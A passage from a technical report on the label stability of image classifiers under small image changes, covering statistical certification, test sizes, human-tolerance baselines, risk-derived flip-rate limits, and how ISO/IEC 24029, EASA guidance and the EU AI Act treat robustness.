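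4. Run the network once on each new image, without altering it, and certify the label if the margin exceeds the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration images have reaches of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.5, and the risk level is 20%. The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest reach, 2.2. A new image with a margin of 3.0 gets a certificate, and one with a margin of 1.5 doesn't, even though its label may be stable.

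A certified label can flip only if the new image's reach is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above 2.2. The new image comes from the same source as the other nine, so its reach is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. Only the top two places are above 2.2, so the probability that the new image's reach is above 2.2 is 20%.

Kalita and Singh set the threshold with 1,000 calibration images and the six mild changes from their earlier tests, including JPEG at quality 75. They ran the rule on 84 combinations of network, dataset and random seed:

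| Risk level | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | Below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The share of images certified at the 5% level was 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10 but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where margins are small compared with the displacements.

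#### What the 5% covers

The guarantee limits images that are certified and then flip to 5% of all images, so the share of certified images that flip can be higher. If 23.2% of images are certified, up to about 22% of those could flip ($0.05/0.232$). If only 1.2% are certified, all of them could flip without violating the guarantee.

The observed flip rate was far below these limits and averaged about 1 per 1,000 certified images. The rule is cautious because it uses the worst of six changes and assumes the whole displacement works against the top label. A developer who wants a strong guarantee about the certified images needs a much lower risk level, which leaves fewer images certified and requires more calibration data. A level of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration images, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list.

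The limit also applies to the average over images, so it can fail for a rare class or an unusual camera. It covers only the changes used in calibration, at the same strengths, so a threshold set with image quality 75 gives no guarantee for quality 40.

Most importantly, the guarantee lapses when new images differ systematically from the calibration images. Kalita and Singh tested this by applying a threshold calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones. The rule certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted images, and none of those flipped. It made no errors but certified too few images to be of much use, and the mathematics does not guarantee that another shift would be as harmless. If a new camera increased the displacements without shrinking the margins, the old threshold would be too low.

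### How many trials a test needs

A developer can also just measure the flip rate and calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. Suppose a test of $n$ independent trials finds no flips. If the true flip rate were $p$, the chance of such a result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

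No flips in 1,000 trials therefore shows that the rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a single flip. Every flip makes the test longer:

| Flips found | Upper limit on the flip rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

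The developer has to set the number of trials in advance, because adding images after each flip until the result looks good raises the chance of a false pass above 5%.

A good classifier can also fail the test. If its true flip rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a flip. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The test needs no labels, so its size is limited mainly by how many pictures can be collected.

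Such low limits rarely apply to current classifiers, whose flip rates under mild changes have typically been between 1% and 10%. Much smaller tests can measure rates that high. If 200 of 10,000 images flip, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%.

### Why copies of one image are not independent

Making 100 altered copies of each of 300 photographs gives less evidence than 30,000 trials on different photographs, because all copies of a photograph start from the same margin. If that margin is large, the prediction may not flip on any copy, and the hundredth copy adds almost nothing to the first. In the shift tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's changed answers also clustered on certain images.

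In the extreme case, all copies of a photograph either flip or don't. The test then contains 300 trials, and finding no flips shows only that the rate is below 1%, a limit 100 times weaker than 0.01%. For cases in between, a standard approximation from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With $m$ photographs, $c$ copies of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between flips of the same photograph, it is

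$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mc}{1 + (c-1)\rho}$$

Even a low correlation of 0.1 makes the 30,000 trials equivalent to only about 2,750 independent ones. Making more copies hardly helps, because that equivalent number can never exceed $m/\rho$, which is 3,000 here.

The safest design uses 30,000 different photographs and applies one randomly chosen change to each. Each change should be about as common in the test as it will be in use. Frames from one video or several scans of one patient cause the same problem as copies, so each video or patient should count once. A developer who wants many copies can treat each photograph as one trial and count a flip if any copy flips. The result is then an upper limit on the share of photographs that flip under at least one of the changes.

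### What is feasible for a large classifier

For a large modern classifier, a flip-rate test is the most practical option. It works for any processing, including JPEG and a phone's camera software, and for a commercial model that returns only a label. The margin rule is a useful addition if the developer can read the logits and the margins are large. It needs one run per image, while smoothing can take thousands. Absolute proofs make sense for small networks with a narrow task, or for a short list of exact operations that a developer can try one by one.

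A developer could also combine the two statistical methods. The product would accept only predictions with a margin above a chosen threshold and send the rest to a person. The developer would then measure the flip rate among the accepted predictions, which should be much lower than the overall rate. If the product accepts 23% of images, the developer would need about 130,000 photographs to get 30,000 accepted ones.

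Neither proofs nor tests of stability show that a label is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "water bottle" would pass all of them. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, certified labels were correct 98.9% of the time at the 5% level, compared with 82.6% for uncertified labels, because large margins tend to go with correct labels. Almost none of the certified labels flipped, but about 1 in 90 was wrong.

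## How much change should a model be required to withstand?

Human tolerance for image changes can help determine which ones a classifier must withstand, but the acceptable failure rate should depend on the harm a wrong label would cause. A usable requirement specifies a perturbation, a range of strengths and a maximum failure rate, and gives a reason for each, whereas "robust to compression" specifies only the perturbation. A requirement that JPEG compression at quality 60 to 95 change at most 0.1% of labels is testable, but the lower limit of 60 and the 0.1% rate still need to be justified.

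### Human vision as the reference

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) test people to set the range of image changes a classifier should withstand. Their principle is that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the classifier's either.

They first needed a scale that works for every kind of change. Software settings don't provide one, because the same brightness setting can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. They therefore used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the altered copy. They define visual change as

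$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. In an example from Hu and colleagues, brightening a photograph of a car gave a visual change of 0.51, and ResNet-50 still labeled it "jeep". Strong blur gave 0.985, and the label changed to a kind of salamander.

The researchers started from 50 image changes in two software libraries and kept those that matched a checklist of computer vision hazards. They then removed changes without a continuous range of strengths and chose one change per hazard, which left eight. About 2,000 people took part online:

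1. Each person saw an image for 0.2 seconds and chose between "car" and "not car".
2. For each of the eight changes, five people judged each of 1,000 photographs and five judged its altered copy. Nobody saw both versions of a photograph.
3. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change. At each level, they calculated how often people were right and how often the answers for the two versions agreed.
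4. They set the limit of human tolerance at the visual change where people's performance fell significantly below its starting level.

They also ran a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10. The table gives the limits for accuracy and for agreement.

| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, agreement | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
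| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shifted color channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | Not tested | Not tested |

(The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness on ImageNet.) Most of these limits are far beyond the mild changes in the earlier flip-rate tests. They also don't carry over from one set of images to another, as the JPEG row shows.

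The limits depend partly on the size of the experiment. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on the originals. A standard test detects a drop only when their accuracy falls below about 92.7% with 250 answers at one level of visual change, or below about 90% with 50 answers. A smaller experiment therefore tends to give a wider range, which makes the requirement harder for the classifier merely because fewer answers were collected.

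### Correct labels and unchanged labels

Hu and colleagues define two requirements for changes within the human range. To meet correctness-preservation, a classifier must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. Checking this requires labeled images.

Prediction-preservation concerns whether a classifier's predictions change, so it can be checked without knowing the correct labels. It requires the share of predictions that stay the same across the whole range of image changes to be at least as high as the share that stay the same under the slightest changes. Hu and colleagues chose this baseline because even a good classifier may not keep every prediction.

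A classifier can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 900 of 1,000 original images:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by the slightest changes | 2% | 2% |
| Labels changed across the whole range | 6% | 2% |
| Right to wrong | 25 images | 20 images |
| Wrong to right | 25 images | 0 images |
| Wrong to another wrong label | 10 images | 0 images |
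| Accuracy across the whole range | 90% | 88% |
| Correctness-preservation | Met | Not met |
| Prediction-preservation | Not met | Met |

In a small real example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet-50 correctly labeled one of three photographs and two of six brightened copies, so its accuracy stayed at a third. It gave five of the six copies the same label as the original photograph, including all three of the least-changed copies. For the sixth, it replaced one wrong label with another.

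Both requirements compare a classifier only with itself, so a classifier that flips 10% of labels under barely visible changes is allowed to flip 10% across the whole range. The human experiments therefore provide a reason for the range of strengths, but not for any particular failure rate.

### Results for 13 classifiers

None of the 13 pretrained classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ImageNet photographs, they lost only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the human range, but on CIFAR-10 they lost 0.8 to 8.0 points.

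The failures were partly due to the test. A classifier passed only if its measured loss plus 1.645 times the statistical uncertainty was zero or less. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the loss was 0.45 points and the uncertainty 0.61, for a total of about 1.45. With that much uncertainty, the network could have passed only by being a full point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. Allowing a loss of 1.5 points would have let it pass, but that limit would also need to be justified.

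Hu and colleagues also compared their results with the standard corruption benchmarks, which use five preset strengths. These are the results for four of the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers under JPEG compression:

| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy in the human range | Labels changed in the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAT | 99.3% | 99.1% | 94.4% | 2.3% |
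| RLATAugMixNoJSD | 99.4% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 6.4% |
| Gauss50percent | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.7% |
| Standard | 99.5% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 6.4% |

RLAT ranks first on the benchmark, but within the human range it lost almost five points of accuracy and came fifth of seven on that measure. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have missed this.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that RLATAugMixNoJSD is accurate but inconsistent. That is doubtful, because the figures in the last column contradict the accuracies. If RLAT's accuracy fell by 4.9 points, at least 4.9% of its labels must have changed, but the column lists 2.3%. The researchers may have swapped the figures for the first two classifiers. Their other example of an accurate but inconsistent classifier, under Gaussian noise, rests on differences of about 0.1 points, which are well within the uncertainty.

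*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from a larger experiment by the same group. The researchers tested 7,718 people on 14 image changes and 16 categories. For the nine changes also in the ImageNet benchmark, the benchmark's images covered only between a third and three fifths of the visual change scale. Under Gaussian noise, one transformer was more accurate than a ConvNeXt network but changed more of its predicted labels.

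The same approach can cover object detection. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) tests separately whether a system finds an object and whether it then labels the object correctly. Two detectors had the same overall score for detecting people, but one was steadier at finding them and the other at labeling them.

### Where human tolerance is the wrong limit

Human tolerance is too lax a standard when a system can or should do better than people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) collected 11,400 answers from 19 people on heavily distorted images and found that the best models matched or outperformed the best person. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, where people saw each image for only 0.2 seconds, the three best networks were more consistent than people at every level of Gaussian noise. A medical system meant to catch what doctors miss, for example, shouldn't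 be allowed to fail on the same cases doctors do.

The standard can also be too strict. The JPEG limit of 0.94 comes from asking people whether a picture shows a car. Compression that strong may preserve the car's outline but erase the characters on its license plate. A model that reads plates would then have to guess to give the same answer, when it would be better to report that the plate is unreadable. Hu and colleagues therefore say that each new task needs its own human data.

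People seem to tolerate less change on harder tasks. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment with 16 categories and 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People's accuracy was statistically unchanged in only seven of those combinations, although many of the distortions were severe.

Average results don't show which images are difficult. Xu and colleagues found that under mild distortion, people's mistakes depend more on the image than on the person, so many people tend to mislabel the same images. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) sorted test images by how many of six people mislabeled them. All six labeled 7,929 images correctly, but none of them recognized the hardest ones.

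Suppose compression makes 25 of 1,000 photographs unrecognizable and leaves the rest as clear as before. People's average accuracy would fall by at most 2.5 percentage points, which a small experiment could miss. If it did, the requirement would include 25 photographs that nobody can recognize. Developers could avoid this by including only altered images that most people still label correctly, but they would need more than five answers per image to identify those images reliably.

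The visual change measure also doesn't cover geometric changes such as shifts and rotations, so it can't set a limit for the one-pixel shifts that cause many of the flips in this report. Researchers could still test people on shifted images directly.

### Starting from the cost of an error

A camera that classifies 10 images a second produces 36,000 labels an hour. If compression flips 1% of them, it changes 360 labels an hour. That may be harmless in a photo archive but unacceptable in a braking system. If the system can tolerate only one changed label an hour, the flip rate must be no higher than 1 in 36,000, or about 0.003%. By the rule in the previous section, demonstrating this would take more than 100,000 independent trials without a flip.

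Voting can relax the requirement for single images. Suppose there are two possible labels and the system takes a majority vote over each group of three images, which gives 12,000 votes an hour. A vote changes only if at least two of its three labels flip. If flips are independent, the probability is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 4 changed votes an hour. If the three labels always flip together, 1% of the votes change, which is 120 an hour. Flips are likely to occur together when the cause persists, such as a dirty lens or the same compression on every frame.

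Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses voting to derive a requirement from risk. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. With a miss rate of 10% per image and independent misses, the probability of failure is

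$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,0.1^i\,0.9^{12-i} \approx 0.00005$$

This is a quarter of the permitted rate, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% per image. But if the misses always occurred together, the system would overlook 10% of the signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent and says developers must check the finished system on realistic sequences. The 10% figure is therefore a reasonable design target, but meeting it doesn't show the system is safe.

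Real errors cluster. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) classified sequences of traffic-sign photographs with simulated rain, dirt and other defects. The error rate was 7.9% for single images, and majority voting reduced it to 3.7% by the tenth image. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen below 0.1%.

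A requirement can account for this by setting a limit for sequences as well as for single images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an automatic emergency brake, allows the system to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 meters. It also requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the system miss no pedestrian within 80 meters more than once. To meet the sequence limit, the system would need a miss rate of at most about 3.3% per image if misses were independent, and 1% if they always occurred together.

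### Counting only the flips that matter

A system that only needs to avoid cars can tolerate a flip from "jeep" to "minivan", but a flip from "pedestrian" to "shadow" could be fatal. Timing and position matter too. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a vehicle loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. In that study, a miss counts as hazardous only if the car is in the region that matters for driving. False alarms may be easier to handle than misses. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), later processing can filter out many false alarms, so designers can accept more of them in exchange for fewer misses.

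These considerations can be combined into a maximum flip rate. Let $h$ be the tolerated number of harmful events per hour and $N$ the number of decisions per hour. Let $s$ be the share of flips that matter for the task, and $v$ the share of those that cause harm despite voting and other safeguards. Then

$$F_{\max} = \frac{h}{N\,s\,v}$$

Suppose the camera is allowed to cause at most one harmful event per 100 hours, 5% of flips matter, and 10% of those get past the safeguards. The maximum flip rate is $0.01/(36{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.1)$, or about 1 in 18,000. If every flip caused harm, the maximum would be 1 in 3.6 million. Because the result depends heavily on the 5% and 10% figures, developers should measure both on recorded sequences from the intended use.

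The error allowance must also cover mistakes on clean images, so image changes can't use all of it. Pai proposes dividing the allowance between the two sources of error but leaves the method to future work. In the runway example, where the classifier may miss up to 10% of the signs, if it already misses 8% in clean images, then compression, blur and other changes can raise the miss rate by at most 2 percentage points.

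## What do standards and regulators ask for?

None of the main European and international texts on this subject sets a maximum flip rate. Most leave developers to choose a limit, justify it and document their tests.

The texts differ in legal weight. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its Article 15 covers the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposed rules for AI in aviation. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, cover the robustness of neural networks in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The aviation industry is writing its own standard, ED-324. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

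| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, in force since August 1, 2024, with later dates for high-risk systems | Maintained performance |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard, published August 2023 | Unchanged outputs over a stated set of inputs |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft standard, text dated December 8, 2025 | Maintained performance or unchanged outputs, within a limit the developer sets |
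| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Documented stability tests |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, published November 10, 2025 | The AI Act's requirements, adapted to aviation |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, published June 3, 2026 | The same framework for more kinds of AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard, due December 31, 2026 | A process for developing and checking machine learning in aircraft systems |

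An example can show what each text would let an assessor conclude. Suppose a developer recompresses 10,000 different photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, and a classifier changes its label for 200 of them, a flip rate of 2%. Of those 200 labels, 100 change from right to wrong, 70 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong label to another, so accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.7%.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2: the same output for every input in a domain

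Part 2 of the ISO series covers formal methods, the mathematical proofs discussed earlier. ISO/IEC (2023) define stability as how much a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, a developer must first state a stability property. The property applies to a domain, a set of possible inputs described by attributes such as brightness or angle. It can be a question with a fixed limit, such as whether the label stays the same at every JPEG quality from 60 to 95, or an open-ended one, such as how low the quality can go before the label changes.

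A stability criterion then establishes whether the property holds. In the 2022 draft of the standard, the criterion applies to the whole domain rather than to a set of test examples (ISO/IEC, 2022). For a classifier, this means checking whether a particular decision holds for every input in the domain. The developer has to state which inputs and outputs the criterion covers and what property to expect.

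The domain a proof covers can be small, because most proofs concern local properties, which are defined around one test image. In the standard's example, a photograph is correctly classified as a car, and the property is that every rotation of it within 5 degrees also gets the label "car". This proof does not cover other photographs. A global property covers all possible inputs, but it is hard to state for images because a single pixel value has no meaning of its own.

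For the example classifier, an assessor could conclude that the global property "no photograph changes its label at quality 75" is false, because one counterexample is enough and there are 200. The local property holds for the other 9,800 photographs, because with one encoder and one setting, each has only one compressed version, which the developer has already tested. Neither conclusion depends on the 2% rate of label changes. Extending the local claim to every quality from 60 to 95 would take 35 more versions of each of these photographs, or 343,000 more runs.

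The published wording has two weaknesses. The 2022 draft stated that changes in the environment are typically not expected to alter the network's output. The published 2023 version replaced "output" with "robustness", which is looser because a network can keep its accuracy while individual labels change. It also has a note stating that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. Read literally, the note would count a classifier as sensitive for keeping the same label when a bottle is replaced by a backpack. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the definition directly above the note and the 2022 draft both imply the opposite.

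### Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3: two tests that can disagree

Part 3 covers statistical methods, which suit large classifiers better. ISO/IEC list it as under development, so the wording below could still change. The vote on the draft closed on April 28, 2026.

The ISO/IEC (2025) draft defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Part 2 treats stability as a matter of degree, so a classifier with a 2% flip rate is fairly stable in that sense, but it doesn't meet the Part 3 definition because its output is not invariant. The draft's tests are less strict than the definition because they allow some failures.

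The first test measures a drop in performance. The developer runs the same evaluation under expected conditions and under altered ones, and subtracts. If $A$ is accuracy and $\tau_A$ is the largest acceptable drop, the classifier passes if

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{perturbed}} < \tau_A$$

The targeted test applies a known perturbation to each input and counts the cases in which the system doesn't respond as specified. For stability, a failure is a changed output, so the failure rate is the flip rate $F$, and the classifier passes if

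$$F < \tau_F$$

Only the performance test needs correct labels. According to the draft, the targeted test is especially useful for stability within the system's intended domain, and the performance test for conditions outside it.

The draft also requires developers to check each part of the domain against its own limit. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs were taken at night and account for 110 of the 200 flips. The daytime flip rate is then 1% and the night rate is 11%.

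| Test | Measured | Limit set beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 0.3 points | 1 point | Robust |
| Changed labels, all photographs | 2% | 3% | Robust |
| Changed labels, all photographs | 2% | 1% | Not robust |
| Changed labels, night photographs | 11% | 3% | Not robust |

All four verdicts follow the draft's rules and come from the same 10,000 photographs. An assessor therefore learns very little from the statement that the classifier "passed a robustness test" unless it also gives the test, the limit and how the data were divided. The draft does require developers to justify how they divide the data, which should discourage them from hiding the night photographs in a larger group.

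Developers must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Darkness and compression are an obvious combination, because phones tend to produce noisier pictures at night and JPEG compression then alters the noise.

#### Setting the limit

The draft requires developers to set their own limit before the assessment, since it contains no universal one. They must base the limit on the task, the domain, the particular use, existing knowledge and good practice, and justify their choice in the documentation. They should do this at the start of the project, when they should also describe the perturbations and their strengths.

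As an exception, a developer who sets no limit at the start must define one during design and development, taking a baseline measurement of performance into account. This is reasonable if the baseline shows what is technically achievable. But a developer who has just measured a flip rate of 2% could set the limit at 3%, and the later test would then do little more than repeat the first measurement.

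The pass rule also does not account for chance, because it compares the measured failure rate with the limit. A test of 100 photographs with one flip gives a rate of 1% and would pass a limit of 2%, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%. With 100 flips in 10,000 photographs, the measured rate is the same, but the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 1.2%. A careful assessor would compare the highest plausible true rate with the limit.

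Some of the draft's other measures are less suitable for setting limits. It restricts two of them to comparing models, one based on how well the data separate and the other on the curvature of the network's output. It places no such restriction on entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the labels. The draft suggests that lower entropy indicates greater robustness, but this is doubtful because doubling every logit lowers the entropy without preventing any flips, and networks can be confidently wrong on noisy images.

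#### After a change of hardware or arithmetic

The draft recommends using statistical methods to check that a change of hardware, arithmetic or software doesn't break the limits from the earlier tests. This retest is optional, because the draft uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO standards, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. Developers who run it must consider, where applicable, how the new arithmetic affects each operation and what happens when software reorders the calculations.

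If the developer converts the example classifier to 8-bit integers, two comparisons are necessary. Running the old and new versions on the same files shows how many labels the conversion changed. Repeating the JPEG test on the new version shows whether it has become more sensitive to compression. If its flip rate has risen from 2% to 3.2%, it no longer meets a 3% limit, even if its accuracy on clean photographs is unchanged. The second comparison matters because switching to 8-bit integers can do more harm in combination with other changes than alone, as in the *SysNoise* tests.

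The draft requires developers to collect representative data regularly during operation and to test the system against the same limits. Higher-risk systems need more frequent tests. Developers of a classifier that receives photographs from phones could then notice, for example, that a messaging app has started compressing pictures more heavily.

#### Robustness through a human operator

A system can also count as robust because it recognizes a difficult input and passes it to a person. The draft allows the assessment to focus on whether this handover works. If the example system sent every photograph with a small margin to a person, and these included 180 of the 200 flips, only 20 changed labels would go unchecked. This would make the whole system steadier without changing the classifier's own stability. An assessor would need to know how many photographs the person has to review, since a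 system that sent every photograph to a person would satisfy the test.

### Aviation: separate evidence for training, the model and the deployed copy

EASA's guidance is more specific about what to test. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) sets out numbered objectives for companies seeking approval. The paper isn't binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects.

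| Objective | What it concerns | Changes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | The learning algorithm | Replaced, noisy or wrongly labeled training data; random starting parameters; training settings |
| LM-12 | The trained model | Expected fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | The trained model in adverse conditions | Snow or fog, inputs outside the intended conditions, attacks |
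| IMP-09 | The deployed model | The same kinds of fluctuation as in LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | The deployed model in adverse conditions | Rare conditions and inputs outside the intended ones |

EASA uses "stability" for expected fluctuations (objective LM-12) and "robustness" for adverse conditions (objective LM-13), whereas the ISO draft treats stability as one of several robustness properties. Compression by the aircraft's camera would fall under LM-12, because the developer can expect it on every flight, while fog would fall under LM-13. A company that has passed an ISO-style robustness test may therefore have covered only one of EASA's two objectives.

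EASA has tried to bring the terms closer together through its research project MLEAP, which was tasked with recommending methods and tools for meeting the objectives (*MLEAP Final Report*). The project's slides list aligning the Concept Paper's definitions with ISO/IEC 24029 as part of the work, and mention empirical, statistical and formal methods as options (*MLEAP Project*, 2023). Issue 2 describes formal methods as promising for LM-13 but apparently limited to local evaluations, which agrees with the results for large networks described earlier.

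#### What coverage means

Objective LM-12 applies to the whole operational design domain, meaning all the conditions for which the developer declares the model fit. The tests must include normal conditions, edge cases (rare in one respect) and corner cases (rare in several respects at once). Objective LM-16 calls for developers to confirm that the stability tests covered the whole domain and that the performance tests covered every pair of its parameters.

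Testing pairs is far less work than testing every combination. If a domain has ten parameters, such as light, distance and rain, with five levels each, there are almost 10 million combinations of levels ($5^{10}$). The ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, so there are only 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. Each test condition sets all ten parameters and covers 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen conditions can be enough. But pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine, such as darkness, rain and heavy compression.

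*On the Applicability of Safety Nets (2026)* instead proposes rounding the inputs to a grid and running the network on every possible combination. This also provides evidence of stability, so no separate stability tests are needed. The method can work for a network with a few numerical inputs. Three inputs with 1,000 levels each give a billion combinations, which a computer can check. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits. That is too many to test, so developers of image classifiers have to choose samples.

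#### The example classifier under EASA's objectives

An assessor could conclude that the developer of the classifier with the 2% flip rate has some of the evidence for LM-12, but only for one kind of compression at one strength. The test provides no evidence for LM-11, which would require training the network several times with small changes and comparing the results. It also does not cover fog or the deployed model.

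The objective also doesn't determine whether a 2% flip rate is acceptable. Under it, developers should "perform and document the verification of the stability" of the model, but it sets no numerical limit. Developers can set a limit themselves, and under objective DA-10 they should verify every requirement they have set for the system. If the safety analysis leads to a maximum flip rate of 0.1% and the developer records it as a requirement, the classifier fails. Without a recorded limit, the 2% is only a documented result.

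EASA is stricter than the ISO draft about deployment. In objective IMP-06, it asks developers to list the properties the model is supposed to have, then verify that conversion and optimization haven't harmed them. In IMP-07, it asks them to analyze differences between the training platform and the one used to check the deployed model, including different mathematical libraries. Developers can skip that analysis if they verify all the model's properties on the final hardware. This is often the safer choice, since several of the conversion faults described earlier changed labels without a software warning.

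A developer who buys a finished network and converts it for a new platform still has to test the stability of both the network and the converted copy. If a supplier delivers the network as software already verified on its hardware, LM-12 doesn't apply, but IMP-09 does. The supplier's documents can help with LM-11, which the buyer usually can't check because it depends on how the network was trained.

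### Changes in aviation since 2024

The Concept Paper was meant to prepare for formal rules, and EASA has started to write them. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways to meet them. EASA presents it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 15. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month consultation and calls the proposal the first step of the rulemaking.

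NPA 2025-07 proposes a general framework for all of aviation, but doesn't yet connect it to the rules for particular products and services. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will do this. Until EU authorities adopt the rules, an assessor can use NPA 2025-07 to see what they may require, but not to judge whether the example classifier complies.

Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. These additions set no maximum flip rate for image classifiers, but they make stability more important in practice because there may be no pilot to notice that a label has changed. Comments were due by August 12, 2026, and EASA (2026) still described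 the issue as proposed in its September overview for other aviation authorities.

The industry standard may supply more of the practical detail. European and American working groups are writing it together under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. The supporting information and use cases, which explain how to apply the standard, are due six months later, on June 30, 2027.

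### The EU AI Act: an "appropriate" level

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The law contains no reference to flip rates and does not require a label to stay the same when someone recompresses a photograph.

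Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. It normally doesn't cover a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, whatever its flip rate. The same network could be covered if it were part of a medical device that needs an independent assessment. The Act applies to aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications instead of applying Article 15 directly.

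For a high-risk system, the 2% flip rate would be relevant but not conclusive evidence. An assessor could reasonably ask why 11% of the labels on night photographs change, and whether that rate is appropriate for the intended use. The Act also requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness for which the developer tested the system, along with known circumstances that could affect them. A developer who knows that labels change more often on night photographs would have good reason to say so there, even though no clause explicitly requires a flip rate.

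Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, largely because the supporting standards were late. The amended text of the law gives the dates that apply to each type of product.

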